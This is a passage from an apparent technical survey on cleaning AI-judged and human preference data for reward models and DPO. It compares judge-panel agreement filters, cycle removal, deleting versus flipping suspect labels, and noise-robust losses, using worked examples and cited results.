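Different models should make more varied errors than one model asked repeatedly. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, used a panel of three models to build training data for a reward model that scores grammar corrections. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each compared two corrections of the same sentence and had to pick a winner. All three agreed on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (60%), and the training set is a random sample of 2,400 of these.

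Ryu and colleagues tested the panel by comparing its verdicts with existing human preferences on a separate benchmark. The last column shows how well the panel would have done if the three judges' errors had been independent.

| Verdict | Measured accuracy | Accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.0% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 75.5% | – |
| Majority of the three | 79.0% | 87% |
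| Unanimous pairs only | 83.1% | 98% |

The majority did slightly worse than the best single judge, and requiring unanimity added only 2.6 points to that judge's accuracy.

These figures also reveal how often the judges agreed. Let $u$ be the share of unanimous pairs and $m$ the majority's accuracy on split pairs. On a split pair, two of the three judges are right if the majority is right, and one is right otherwise, so the average judge's accuracy there is $(1+m)/3$. This gives two equations:

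$$0.831u + m(1-u) = 0.790, \qquad 0.831u + \tfrac{1+m}{3}(1-u) = 0.773$$

The solution is $u \approx 0.80$ and $m \approx 0.62$. Independent judges with these accuracies would have been unanimous on only 47% of pairs. All three contradicted the human preference on about 13.5% of pairs, versus 1.1% if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.6, even though the models come from three different companies.

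Some of that correlation may come from the human labels. If a label is wrong or a matter of taste, three good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. The figure therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often the models share a real error.

Ryu and colleagues also had four people judge 50 unanimous pairs and 50 split ones. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner for 31 of the unanimous pairs, and the judges had picked the same winner in 24 of these (77%). At least three people agreed on 19 of the split pairs, and the judges' majority matched their choice in 11 (58%). The match rate was higher for unanimous pairs, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also did not train a reward model on unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear whether the filter improved the final model.

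When choosing a second judge, a developer may do better with a less accurate model whose errors overlap less with the first judge's. Suppose the first judge is 80% accurate. If the second is also 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they agree on 90% of pairs, and 83% of those labels are correct. If the second is only 72% accurate but the correlation is 0.2, they agree on 70% of pairs, and 87% of those labels are correct. A few hundred human-labeled pairs are enough to estimate accuracy and correlation roughly, so it makes sense to measure both before paying for a full run.

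### Checking labels with a reward model

A reward model can serve as a second judge that takes little compute. It scores each response separately, so it has no position bias. The filter keeps a pair only if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

Djuhera and colleagues used this test in their audit, where a reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in four of the five public datasets they checked: UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 preference data, a mixture called ORPO, and HelpSteer, whose ratings came from people. The reward model disagreed less often on the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response is a copy of the code with bugs added on purpose.

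The reward model's training data included UltraFeedback, so it would tend to repeat that dataset's labels, including the wrong ones. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a second reward model on two of the datasets and found broadly similar score gaps, but the second model produced more extreme disagreements with the labels.

The share of wrong labels implied by a given agreement rate depends on the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reward model agrees with 75% of the labels, and its errors are independent of the label errors. If it is right on 85% of pairs, then 86% of the original labels are correct. Keeping only the pairs where it agrees with the label raises this to 97%, but about half of the deleted pairs had correct labels. If the reward model is right on only 80% of pairs, then 92% of the original labels are correct, and 73% of the deleted pairs had correct labels.

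Djuhera and colleagues tested this filter by running DPO on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels. They also tried keeping only pairs with a score gap above the 60th percentile. The table shows average scores on two groups of six benchmarks from two versions of a public leaderboard.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, group 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, group 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, group 1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, group 2 |
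|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.46 | 39.21 | 65.74 | 47.44 |
| Reward model backs the label | 63.98 | 39.61 | 66.02 | 47.73 |
| Large score gap only | 63.22 | 37.70 | 65.42 | 46.59 |

Checking the label raised all four averages by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered them all. The gap rule discards more than half the data, so some of the drop may come from the smaller training set. Without a run that removes the same number of pairs at random, it is hard to tell how much the choice of pairs mattered for either filter. The gains from the label check are also small and come from human-labelled data and DPO, so they only weakly support using it on synthetic pairs and don't support using it to train a reward model. The UltraMix dataset, from the same researchers, uses the label check as one of several filters.

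If a developer filters pairs with one reward model and trains another on what remains, the new model can only learn from labels that the old one accepted. The new model would then find it hard to correct the old one's mistakes, so it is better to filter with a reward model trained on different data.

### Removing cycles

The filters so far look at one pair at a time. When a prompt has several responses, verdicts on different pairs can also contradict each other, as in the A-B-C cycles described earlier. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, treat such contradictions as a sign of bad data and remove them in five steps:

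1. Judge every pair of responses to a prompt in both orders. If both verdicts pick the same winner, draw an arrow from the loser to the winner. If they differ, record a tie as an arrow in each direction.
2. Find each group in which every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Any cycle lies inside such a group.
3. Count each response's wins, with a tie counting as a win for both sides.
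4. Rank the responses within each group by their wins, and treat equal counts as a tie.
5. Keep only the original verdicts that match the new ranking.

Suppose the judge ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, except that it prefers D to A. A and B now have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the new ranking ties A and B for first and C and D for last. Three verdicts match this ranking: A over C, B over C and B over D. The filter drops D over A, which caused the cycle, but it also drops A over B and C over D because the new ranking ties those pairs.

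Deleting only D over A would have left a consistent ranking with five of the six verdicts. The extra deletions matter less when each prompt has more responses. With the 14 per prompt that Yu and colleagues used, judging the worst response better than the best would lead to deleting three of 91 verdicts. For a dataset like UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt, deleting as few verdicts as possible seems better.

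Yu and colleagues used the filtered verdicts to train judges rather than reward models or policies. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model, supplied the verdicts, and the filter kept about 80% of them. They then trained a 7B model on five datasets and measured how many responses in a test set fell into a group with contradictory verdicts:

| Judge | Responses in contradictory groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% |
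| 7B model, trained on all verdicts | 59.9% |
| 7B model, trained after removing 20% at random | 60.1% |
| 7B model, trained on filtered verdicts | 46.7% |

The random control shows that the improvement in consistency didn't come from less data. But consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle. Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on average, and Yu and colleagues didn't report it for the random control.

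Many of these contradictions may be ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six judges on two collections of school texts and student essays and found almost no strict cycles in groups of three texts. The usual pattern was that the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C, but preferred A to C. This is reasonable if each difference is too small to notice but the two together are not. The ELSPR measure counts all three responses as contradictory, so the 68% can include responses that are not in true cycles.

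### Why a good judge should waver on close pairs

Brocai and Becker raise a broader objection to agreement filters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is better by Δ should win with probability σ(Δ). When Δ is 0.2, that probability is 55%, and two independent verdicts from a judge that follows these probabilities will disagree about half the time. When Δ is 3, the probability is 95%, and the two verdicts will match 91% of the time.

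The measurements fit this pattern. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 80% of all pairs, 66% of the quarter with the closest human ratings, and 96% of the quarter with the ratings furthest apart.

A judge can be useful even if its verdict usually changes when the two texts are swapped. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs, so an order-swap filter would have discarded the rest. Yet the ranking built from all its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

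Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.56 for overall consistency and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. Twelve data points from educational texts are limited evidence. The ranking method also compares each text many times, so random errors average out, while many preference sets compare each response only once.

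Keeping only pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders changes the mix of training pairs. Suppose a set has 500 close pairs with a gap of 0.2 and 500 easy pairs with a gap of 3. With the judge described above, this filter keeps about 252 of the close pairs and 455 of the easy pairs. The share of easy pairs rises from 50% to 64%, although the judge made no more errors than the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

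The second consequence is less obvious. The odds that the better response wins one verdict are $e^{\Delta}$ to 1. Among pairs where two independent verdicts match, they become

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta)^2}{\sigma(-\Delta)^2} = e^{2\Delta}$$

A reward model trained on these pairs will therefore learn a score gap of 2Δ instead of Δ. Requiring $n$ matching verdicts multiplies the gap by $n$. The ranking of responses doesn't change, but the reward model becomes overconfident. For DPO, doubling every gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so the policy moves further from the reference model than the developer intended.

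Soft labels avoid both effects. A pair with five of eight verdicts for A gets a label of 0.625, and a pair whose verdict flips when the responses are swapped gets 0.5. If a pipeline accepts only hard labels, the developer can at least handle disagreements according to the score gap. Disagreement on a pair with a large gap suggests a judging error, so the pair should be rechecked. Disagreement on a close pair is normal, and deleting the pair mainly saves compute.

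### When disagreement reflects taste

Some disagreements would remain even if every judge were perfect. When a user asks for an explanation of inflation without specifying a length, some people will prefer two sentences and others two pages. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 65.7% between human annotators on open-ended prompts.

They also show how a cycle can arise without any mistake. Suppose three responses differ in rigour, vividness and richness of detail:

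| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

If the response that is better on two of the three qualities wins, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three verdicts are correct under that rule, and each pair contains information about a trade-off, but a cycle filter would delete all three pairs.

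Requiring agreement can also make people's preferences look much less divided than they are. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and each of three judges independently reflects the view of one randomly chosen person. The judges will be unanimous 37% of the time, and 93% of those unanimous verdicts will favour A. A reward model trained on them will learn to predict preferences as if only 7% of people disagreed.

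In practice, judges are not independent, so their agreement can hide disagreement among people. In the grammar study, people reached no consensus on 19 of the 50 pairs where all three models agreed. A unanimous panel is therefore poor evidence that people would agree, and the filter can keep contested pairs with labels that look certain.

Developers can separate taste from error by asking each judge for a verdict on each quality as well as an overall winner. If the judges disagree about whether a fact is true or a program runs, a search or a test can settle it. If they agree on the facts but differ on length or tone, the pair should keep a soft label, ideally based on a sample of human votes. If the product needs a particular style, the developer can add that preference to the judges' instructions and have them judge the pair again, so that the label reflects a deliberate choice.

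## Dropping, flipping or relabelling a suspect pair

When a filter flags a pair as suspect, most pipelines delete it. A developer can also flip the label, relabel the pair with a better judge, or keep the pair but give it less weight. The best choice depends mainly on how many of the flags are correct.

### What happens to 1,000 flagged pairs

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and 60% of the flagged pairs have the wrong label. Among the other 9,000 pairs, 10% of labels are wrong. Deleting the flagged pairs removes 600 errors but also loses 400 correct labels. Flipping them corrects the 600 errors but makes the 400 correct labels wrong.

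| Treatment | Right labels among the 1,000 | Wrong labels among the 1,000 | Wrong labels in the whole set | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 400 | 600 | 15.0% | 70.0 |
| Delete | – | – | 10.0% | 75.9 |
| Flip | 600 | 400 | 13.0% | 74.0 |
| Flip, at one-fifth weight | 600 | 400 | 10.7% (by weight) | 76.1 |
| Judge again, with 80% accuracy | 800 | 200 | 11.0% | 78.0 |

The last column is a rough measure of how much a model can learn from the whole set. It is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the square root of the number of pairs, because random variation in that difference grows at about that rate.

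By this measure, flipping flagged pairs is better than leaving them alone but worse than deleting them. Flipping becomes better than deletion only when about 70% of the flags are correct. If fewer than about 30% are correct, leaving the pairs alone is better.

Relabelling with a new judge also has to get about 70% of the labels right to beat deletion. The judge needs that accuracy on the flagged pairs, which are often the hardest in the set, so its overall accuracy can be misleading. Reducing a pair's weight is safer but gains little here. A soft label of 0.6 in favour of the originally rejected response has about the same effect at the start of training as flipping the pair and giving it one-fifth weight.

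These thresholds assume that errors are random and that one response is better. If both responses are bad, or the prompt is too vague to answer, neither label is useful, so flipping can't help. Checking 100 flagged pairs by hand gives a rough estimate of the flag's accuracy. If the true figure is 60%, the estimate will usually fall between 50% and 70%.

### PrefCleanBench

The broadest comparison of these treatments is PrefCleanBench, the 2025 benchmark in which Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods. Five ways of flagging a pair appear twice, once with deletion and once with flipping, and three more only delete:

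| What triggers the flag | Treatments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Delete, flip |
| The score gap is among the smallest under eight reward models trained on the same dataset | Delete, flip |
| More than half of six public reward models prefer the rejected response | Delete, flip |
| All six prefer the rejected response | Delete, flip |
| The difference in "instruction-following difficulty" between the two responses is among the smallest | Delete, flip |
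| The chosen response's difficulty is too high or too low | Delete |
| The prompt has few topic tags | Delete |
| The prompt's tags already appear in the selected data | Delete |

Instruction-following difficulty compares how well a language model predicts the response with and without the prompt.

The four datasets were Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs, labelled by humans), UltraFeedback (54,825, labelled by GPT-4), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996, labelled by humans and AI together) and HelpSteer2 (8,677, labelled by humans). For each original or cleaned version of a dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then ran DPO on the pairs, making one pass through the data in each stage.

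GPT-4o compared each resulting policy's responses to 200 test prompts with those of the policy trained on uncleaned data, judging each pair in both orders. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the new policy won or tied. A reward model not used in the cleaning also scored the responses. The table gives the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
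|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |
| GPT-4o alone, delete | 6.113 (49.0%) | 4.189 (67.5%) | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.657 (47.0%) |
| GPT-4o alone, flip | 5.766 (57.0%) | 3.991 (58.5%) | 5.745 (62.5%) | 5.300 (51.5%) |

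Deleting the pairs flagged by majority vote gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on each of the four datasets. Deletion gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons, one for each of the five flags on each dataset. Two of the four exceptions involved the unanimous vote, which is the strictest flag and so probably has the fewest false alarms.

To see why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and 50 that it had passed. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or invented, so neither label was useful. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

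Most disagreements between GPT-4o and the majority involved responses of similar quality, including pairs in which both were harmful. GPT-4o had to choose one response, so it had about an even chance of agreeing with the label and keeping such a pair.

Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20% to 30%, but the results for the score-gap method are uneven:

| Pairs deleted | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
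|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

On UltraFeedback, the reward fell with every increase in the share of pairs deleted. On HelpSteer2, deleting 10% of the pairs did much worse than deleting 20%, which is hard to explain unless chance differences between training runs are large.

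### How far to trust the benchmark

The win-tie rates are weak evidence. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone is about six points in either direction, and because ties count in the new policy's favour, the break-even point is above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates above 50%, but only three raised the average reward.

Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for the score-gap and difficulty-gap methods and reported the best result, which favors those methods. Majority voting doesn't require choosing a removal rate, so this selection doesn't explain its lead.

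In its results on PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that all six reward models flagged cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273. But deleting the pairs that a majority flagged, which include all of those and more, raised it to 8.478. Label quality alone can't easily explain both results.

PrefCleanBench's design may also exaggerate the harm from flipping. The cleaned data went into the supervised stage as well as DPO, so flipping a pair trained the model to imitate the response originally labelled as worse. Training a reward model, which the benchmark did not test, does not involve imitating either response.

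The UltraFeedback results matter most for synthetic pairs. Majority-vote deletion raised the average reward there by only 0.144. A second reward model scored the policy trained on the cleaned data slightly lower than the original, at 0.560 against 0.563, while a third scored it slightly higher. When Yeh and Li tried four other base models on UltraFeedback, the average reward rose for two and fell for two. The benchmark gives a good reason to prefer deletion to flipping, but little evidence that either helps much on AI-labelled data.

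### When flipping helped

Flipping has done better with reward models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, introduced the score-gap flag that Yeh and Li later tested. They trained ten reward models on the same human-labelled pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the label.

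GPT-4 then labelled a separate validation set. It agreed with only 16% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, compared with 54% near a gap of zero and 96% at the largest gaps. If GPT-4 is right, flipping suits the most negative pairs, where about 84% of the original labels are wrong, but not pairs near zero, where about 46% are wrong.

Reward models trained only on the lowest-gap pairs did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved them. Wang and colleagues concluded that flipping and label smoothing work if one can identify the noisy pairs accurately.

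Skywork-Reward-V2 tested flipping on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million of their 40 million pairs, and an 8B reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. An experimental version added pairs from the 14 million discards with their labels flipped. It averaged 88.6 and improved on all seven benchmarks. In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the data, adding flipped discards also helped at every stage of curation.

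The flags in that pipeline drew on human judgment. One of the automatic checks compared labels with the predictions of a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The language model judges were also given similar pairs that people had already labelled. On the human-verified set, these judges agreed with people on 93% of objective questions and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 75% and 63% for judges without human guidance.

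These differences matter a great deal for flipping. If a share $n$ of labels is wrong and a judge is right with probability $a$, independently of the label errors, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{na}{na+(1-n)(1-a)}$$

Treating agreement with people as accuracy gives these figures:

| Judge | Accuracy | Flags that are right, if 30% of labels are wrong | Flags that are right, if 10% of labels are wrong |
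|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, subjective questions | 63% | 42% | 16% |
| Unguided, objective questions | 75% | 56% | 25% |
| Human-guided, subjective questions | 84% | 69% | 37% |
| Human-guided, objective questions | 93% | 85% | 60% |

In the noisier set, the human-guided judge is accurate enough to justify flipping on objective questions and borderline on subjective ones. In the cleaner set, even a judge that is right 93% of the time doesn't reach the 70% threshold. Flipping therefore requires a more accurate judge as the data gets cleaner.

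Scale may also help explain why Skywork's results differ from PrefCleanBench's. Millions of discarded pairs may cover subjects that the remaining data lacks, and a large project can afford the human labels that make flags reliable. Size alone doesn't make bad flips harmless, though, because the 70% threshold is about the same for small and large datasets. No experiment here used the same flags to train both reward models and policies, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

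Flipping can help DPO too. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that conflicted with its reward model's prediction, which was 25% of a human-labelled dialogue set and 20% of a summarisation set. DPO improved more with the flipped labels than with the originals. However, this only compares flipping with leaving the labels alone, and by the earlier calculation, only about half the flags need to be right for flipping to do better.

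### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach is to keep every pair and change the loss. Random label errors do less visible damage to a reward model than one might expect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in a human preference set and trained two reward models on it. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for DeBERTa, a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger Gemma 2 2B. Pairwise accuracy did not track this decline. With half the labels swapped, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so the model relied on length when the labels carried no information.

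Label smoothing assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. Write $\mathcal{L}(c,r)$ for the ordinary loss with the given label and $\mathcal{L}(r,c)$ for the loss with the label flipped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{smooth} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)$$

This has the same effect as giving every pair a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, raising the score difference above 2.20 does not lower the loss. The DPO version is called conservative DPO (cDPO).

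Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this with a loss called rDPO, which subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rDPO} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the planet example, rDPO with $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 changes the loss from 0.371 to 0.104 for the right label and from 1.171 to 1.438 for the wrong one. If the label is right 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 1.438 = 0.371, which equals the uncorrected loss for the right label. The same correction works for the Bradley-Terry loss.

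The correction can't restore lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction ε of labels is wrong, reaching the same guaranteed performance takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The loss also increases each pair's gradient weight by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is one-third for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With that setting, the weight never falls below one-third, even once the model fits a label, so training keeps pushing the model toward wrong labels too. These errors cancel across many similar pairs, but a model that can memorise individual pairs may not benefit from the cancellation.

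In the original experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film-review pairs and scored the resulting text from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment:

| Loss | Policy tuned directly with DPO | Policy trained against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, noisy labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, noisy labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
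| Corrected loss, noisy labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction worked well for both routes, but it was tested on random flips in a simple task, which is the ideal case for it. In PrefCleanBench, rDPO on uncleaned data earned a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Deleting pairs by majority vote improved rDPO on all four, so rDPO was not a substitute for cleaning.

Label smoothing has also done poorly on UltraFeedback when no labels were artificially flipped. In *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), three models tuned with cDPO won between 47% and 49% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's own evaluation prompts.

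During training, PLC-DPO compares the policy's current preference for each pair's chosen response with a running average over recent pairs. A preference well above average suggests a correct label, one well below suggests an incorrect label, and one near the average suggests a tie. Based on this comparison, the loss for each pair mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label flipped, and a term that discourages a strong preference either way.

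PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested a 1.5B model on four benchmarks:

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie term | 57.6% |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, with no flips or ties | 53.4% |
| No flipping | 51.6% |
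| No warm-up or confidence check | 48.9% |

Flipping contributed much more than reducing weights, but only with safeguards. The full method starts with ordinary DPO and later applies its corrections most strongly where it is most confident. Without these safeguards, it did worse than DPO. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a policy that judges its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes.

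### Estimating the noise for each response

Label smoothing and rDPO use one error rate for the whole dataset, though some labels are much easier to get wrong than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a rate for each response with the help of a small set of trusted labels. Their method works on single responses labelled good or bad, rather than on preference pairs, and has three steps:

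1. A small network predicts two error rates for each response: $\mu$, the chance that a good response gets the label "bad", and $\nu$, the chance that a bad one gets the label "good". It uses them to convert the observed label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the true label, $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$.
2. Training adjusts the network until the responses with estimated labels resemble those with trusted labels. The measure is optimal transport, the lowest total cost of matching one collection to the other. A match costs more when the labels differ or the texts have distant embeddings, so each noisy label is compared mainly with trusted labels on similar text.
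3. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss that uses each response's own two rates. When the two rates are equal, the correction has the same form as rDPO's.

For example, if $\mu$ = 0.1 and $\nu$ = 0.2, an observed "good" becomes 1.143 and an observed "bad" becomes −0.286. Neither is a valid label, but they average to the correct one. The average is 0.9 × 1.143 + 0.1 × (−0.286) = 1 for a truly good response and 0.2 × 1.143 + 0.8 × (−0.286) = 0 for a truly bad one.

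Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They converted existing ratings into good and bad labels, set aside 5% as the trusted set, and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by response. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Reward model | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
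| Corrected loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate error rates account for much of the improvement, especially on HelpSteer. Policies trained against the reward model also improved. Qwen3 8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a safety test, after training against the CleanRM reward model, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef and 0.665 with no correction. On UltraFeedback, the benefit from more trusted labels levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or roughly 3% of the training data.

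The noise in these experiments was artificial, and Pan and colleagues leave the extension to preference pairs for future work. Their trusted labels were the original labels before corruption. For UltraFeedback, these were GPT-4's ratings, so the experiment shows that CleanRM can recover those ratings from a corrupted copy. Correcting GPT-4's own mistakes would require trusted labels from a more reliable source, such as careful human checks.

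## Selecting pairs by score gap and difficulty

Developers often have more pairs than they need after cleaning, and a common way to choose among them is by score gap. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept the pairs with the largest gaps, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) kept those with the smallest. Both methods produced better models than random subsets of the same size. The papers' advice conflicts partly because they measured different gaps.

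### Three different gaps

A score gap is always the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, but the scores can come from three places:

| Gap | Definition | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| External | $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$ | A separate reward model or judge sees a clear difference in quality |
| Implicit | $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r\mid x)}$ | Preference tuning has already moved this policy towards the chosen response |
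| Log-probability | $\log\pi_{ref}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{ref}(y_r\mid x)$ | The untuned model already finds the chosen response more likely |

The three gap measures can disagree about a single pair. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and a tuned policy gives them −110 and −105. The log-probability gap under the reference model is −20. With β = 0.1, the implicit gap is 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.5. The gap under an external reward model might be 0.1, which is nearly a tie.

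### What the gradient depends on

A pair's weight in the gradient of the Bradley-Terry or DPO loss is $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the gap under the model being trained. This weight falls from 0.88 at a gap of −2 to 0.50 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4.

The external gap doesn't appear in this formula. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that every pair starts DPO with an implicit reward gap of zero and a weight of ½, regardless of the judge's scores. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that, for a simplified policy that scores responses by fixed features, each update is the weight times the difference between the two responses' features. Early in training, when the weights are still near ½, the pairs whose features differ most therefore change such a model most.

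The loss already reduces the weight of easy pairs as training goes on, which is part of what small-gap selection is meant to do. Deleting those pairs before training mainly saves compute.

### Evidence for large gaps

Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on the reward-modelling portion of HH-RLHF, the human-labelled Anthropic dataset also used in PrefCleanBench. They scored the same pairs with this model and ranked them by the absolute gap between the two responses' scores. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs and used reinforcement learning to tune policies against those models.

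Their argument starts from the fact that each pair has only one label, although repeated votes would favour the chosen response with some probability $p$ below 1. The usual loss treats the winner as certain. For a pair with gap $g$, it differs from the loss that allows for split votes by $(1-p)g$. Lin and colleagues average the square of this error over the dataset and write it as a product:

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[g^2]$$

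The bracketed term is small when $p$ is close to 1 and similar across pairs, which favours large, consistent gaps. Collecting more votes would also reduce the error, but each pair would need an estimated 28 to 97 votes when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The product treats $p$ and $g$ as independent, but the Bradley-Terry model makes $p = \sigma(g)$. With that link, the squared error of a pair is $g^2\sigma(-g)^2$, which is 0.008 at a gap of 0.2, 0.078 at 1.3 and 0.020 at 3. Pairs with medium gaps then have the largest error and those with the smallest gaps have almost none, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

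The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned policy's response over the dataset's chosen response on 512 test prompts. It gives the best result among the sizes tried for each kind of subset.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
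| Llama 2 7B, tuned with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The advantage over random subsets is 6 to 11 points, more than the sampling error of about four points on each figure. But the reward models did not rank held-out pairs noticeably better. Their "calibrated accuracy", the average probability they give to the human-preferred response, did rise, but it rises whenever scores spread further apart, as they do after an agreement filter. Larger score differences also make the penalty for drifting from the reference policy relatively weaker, so some of the gain may come from a more aggressive policy update. A run with rescaled scores would test this.

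*Decomposing the Delta* supports selecting pairs with large score gaps for DPO on reasoning. It paired solutions from a 32B model with solutions from a 3B model and had a judge rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, averaging five ratings per quality. It then trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in each quality. On hard mathematics, training on all 16,500 pairs gave 60% accuracy. The sets of 5,000 scored within 0.65 points of that, and some scored higher. Sets of 1,000 improved on the untuned model by up to 2.3 points.

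Step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before, was the most consistent criterion. Its top 1,000 pairs were 87% the same as those for the coherence of the overall strategy. For factuality and conciseness the overlap was only 28%, yet selecting by these also worked fairly well. A random set of 5,000 might have done about as well, but the paper reports no such control. The result is good evidence that the model didn't need all 16,500 pairs, but weaker evidence that 5,000 were enough because their score gaps were large.

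### Evidence for small gaps

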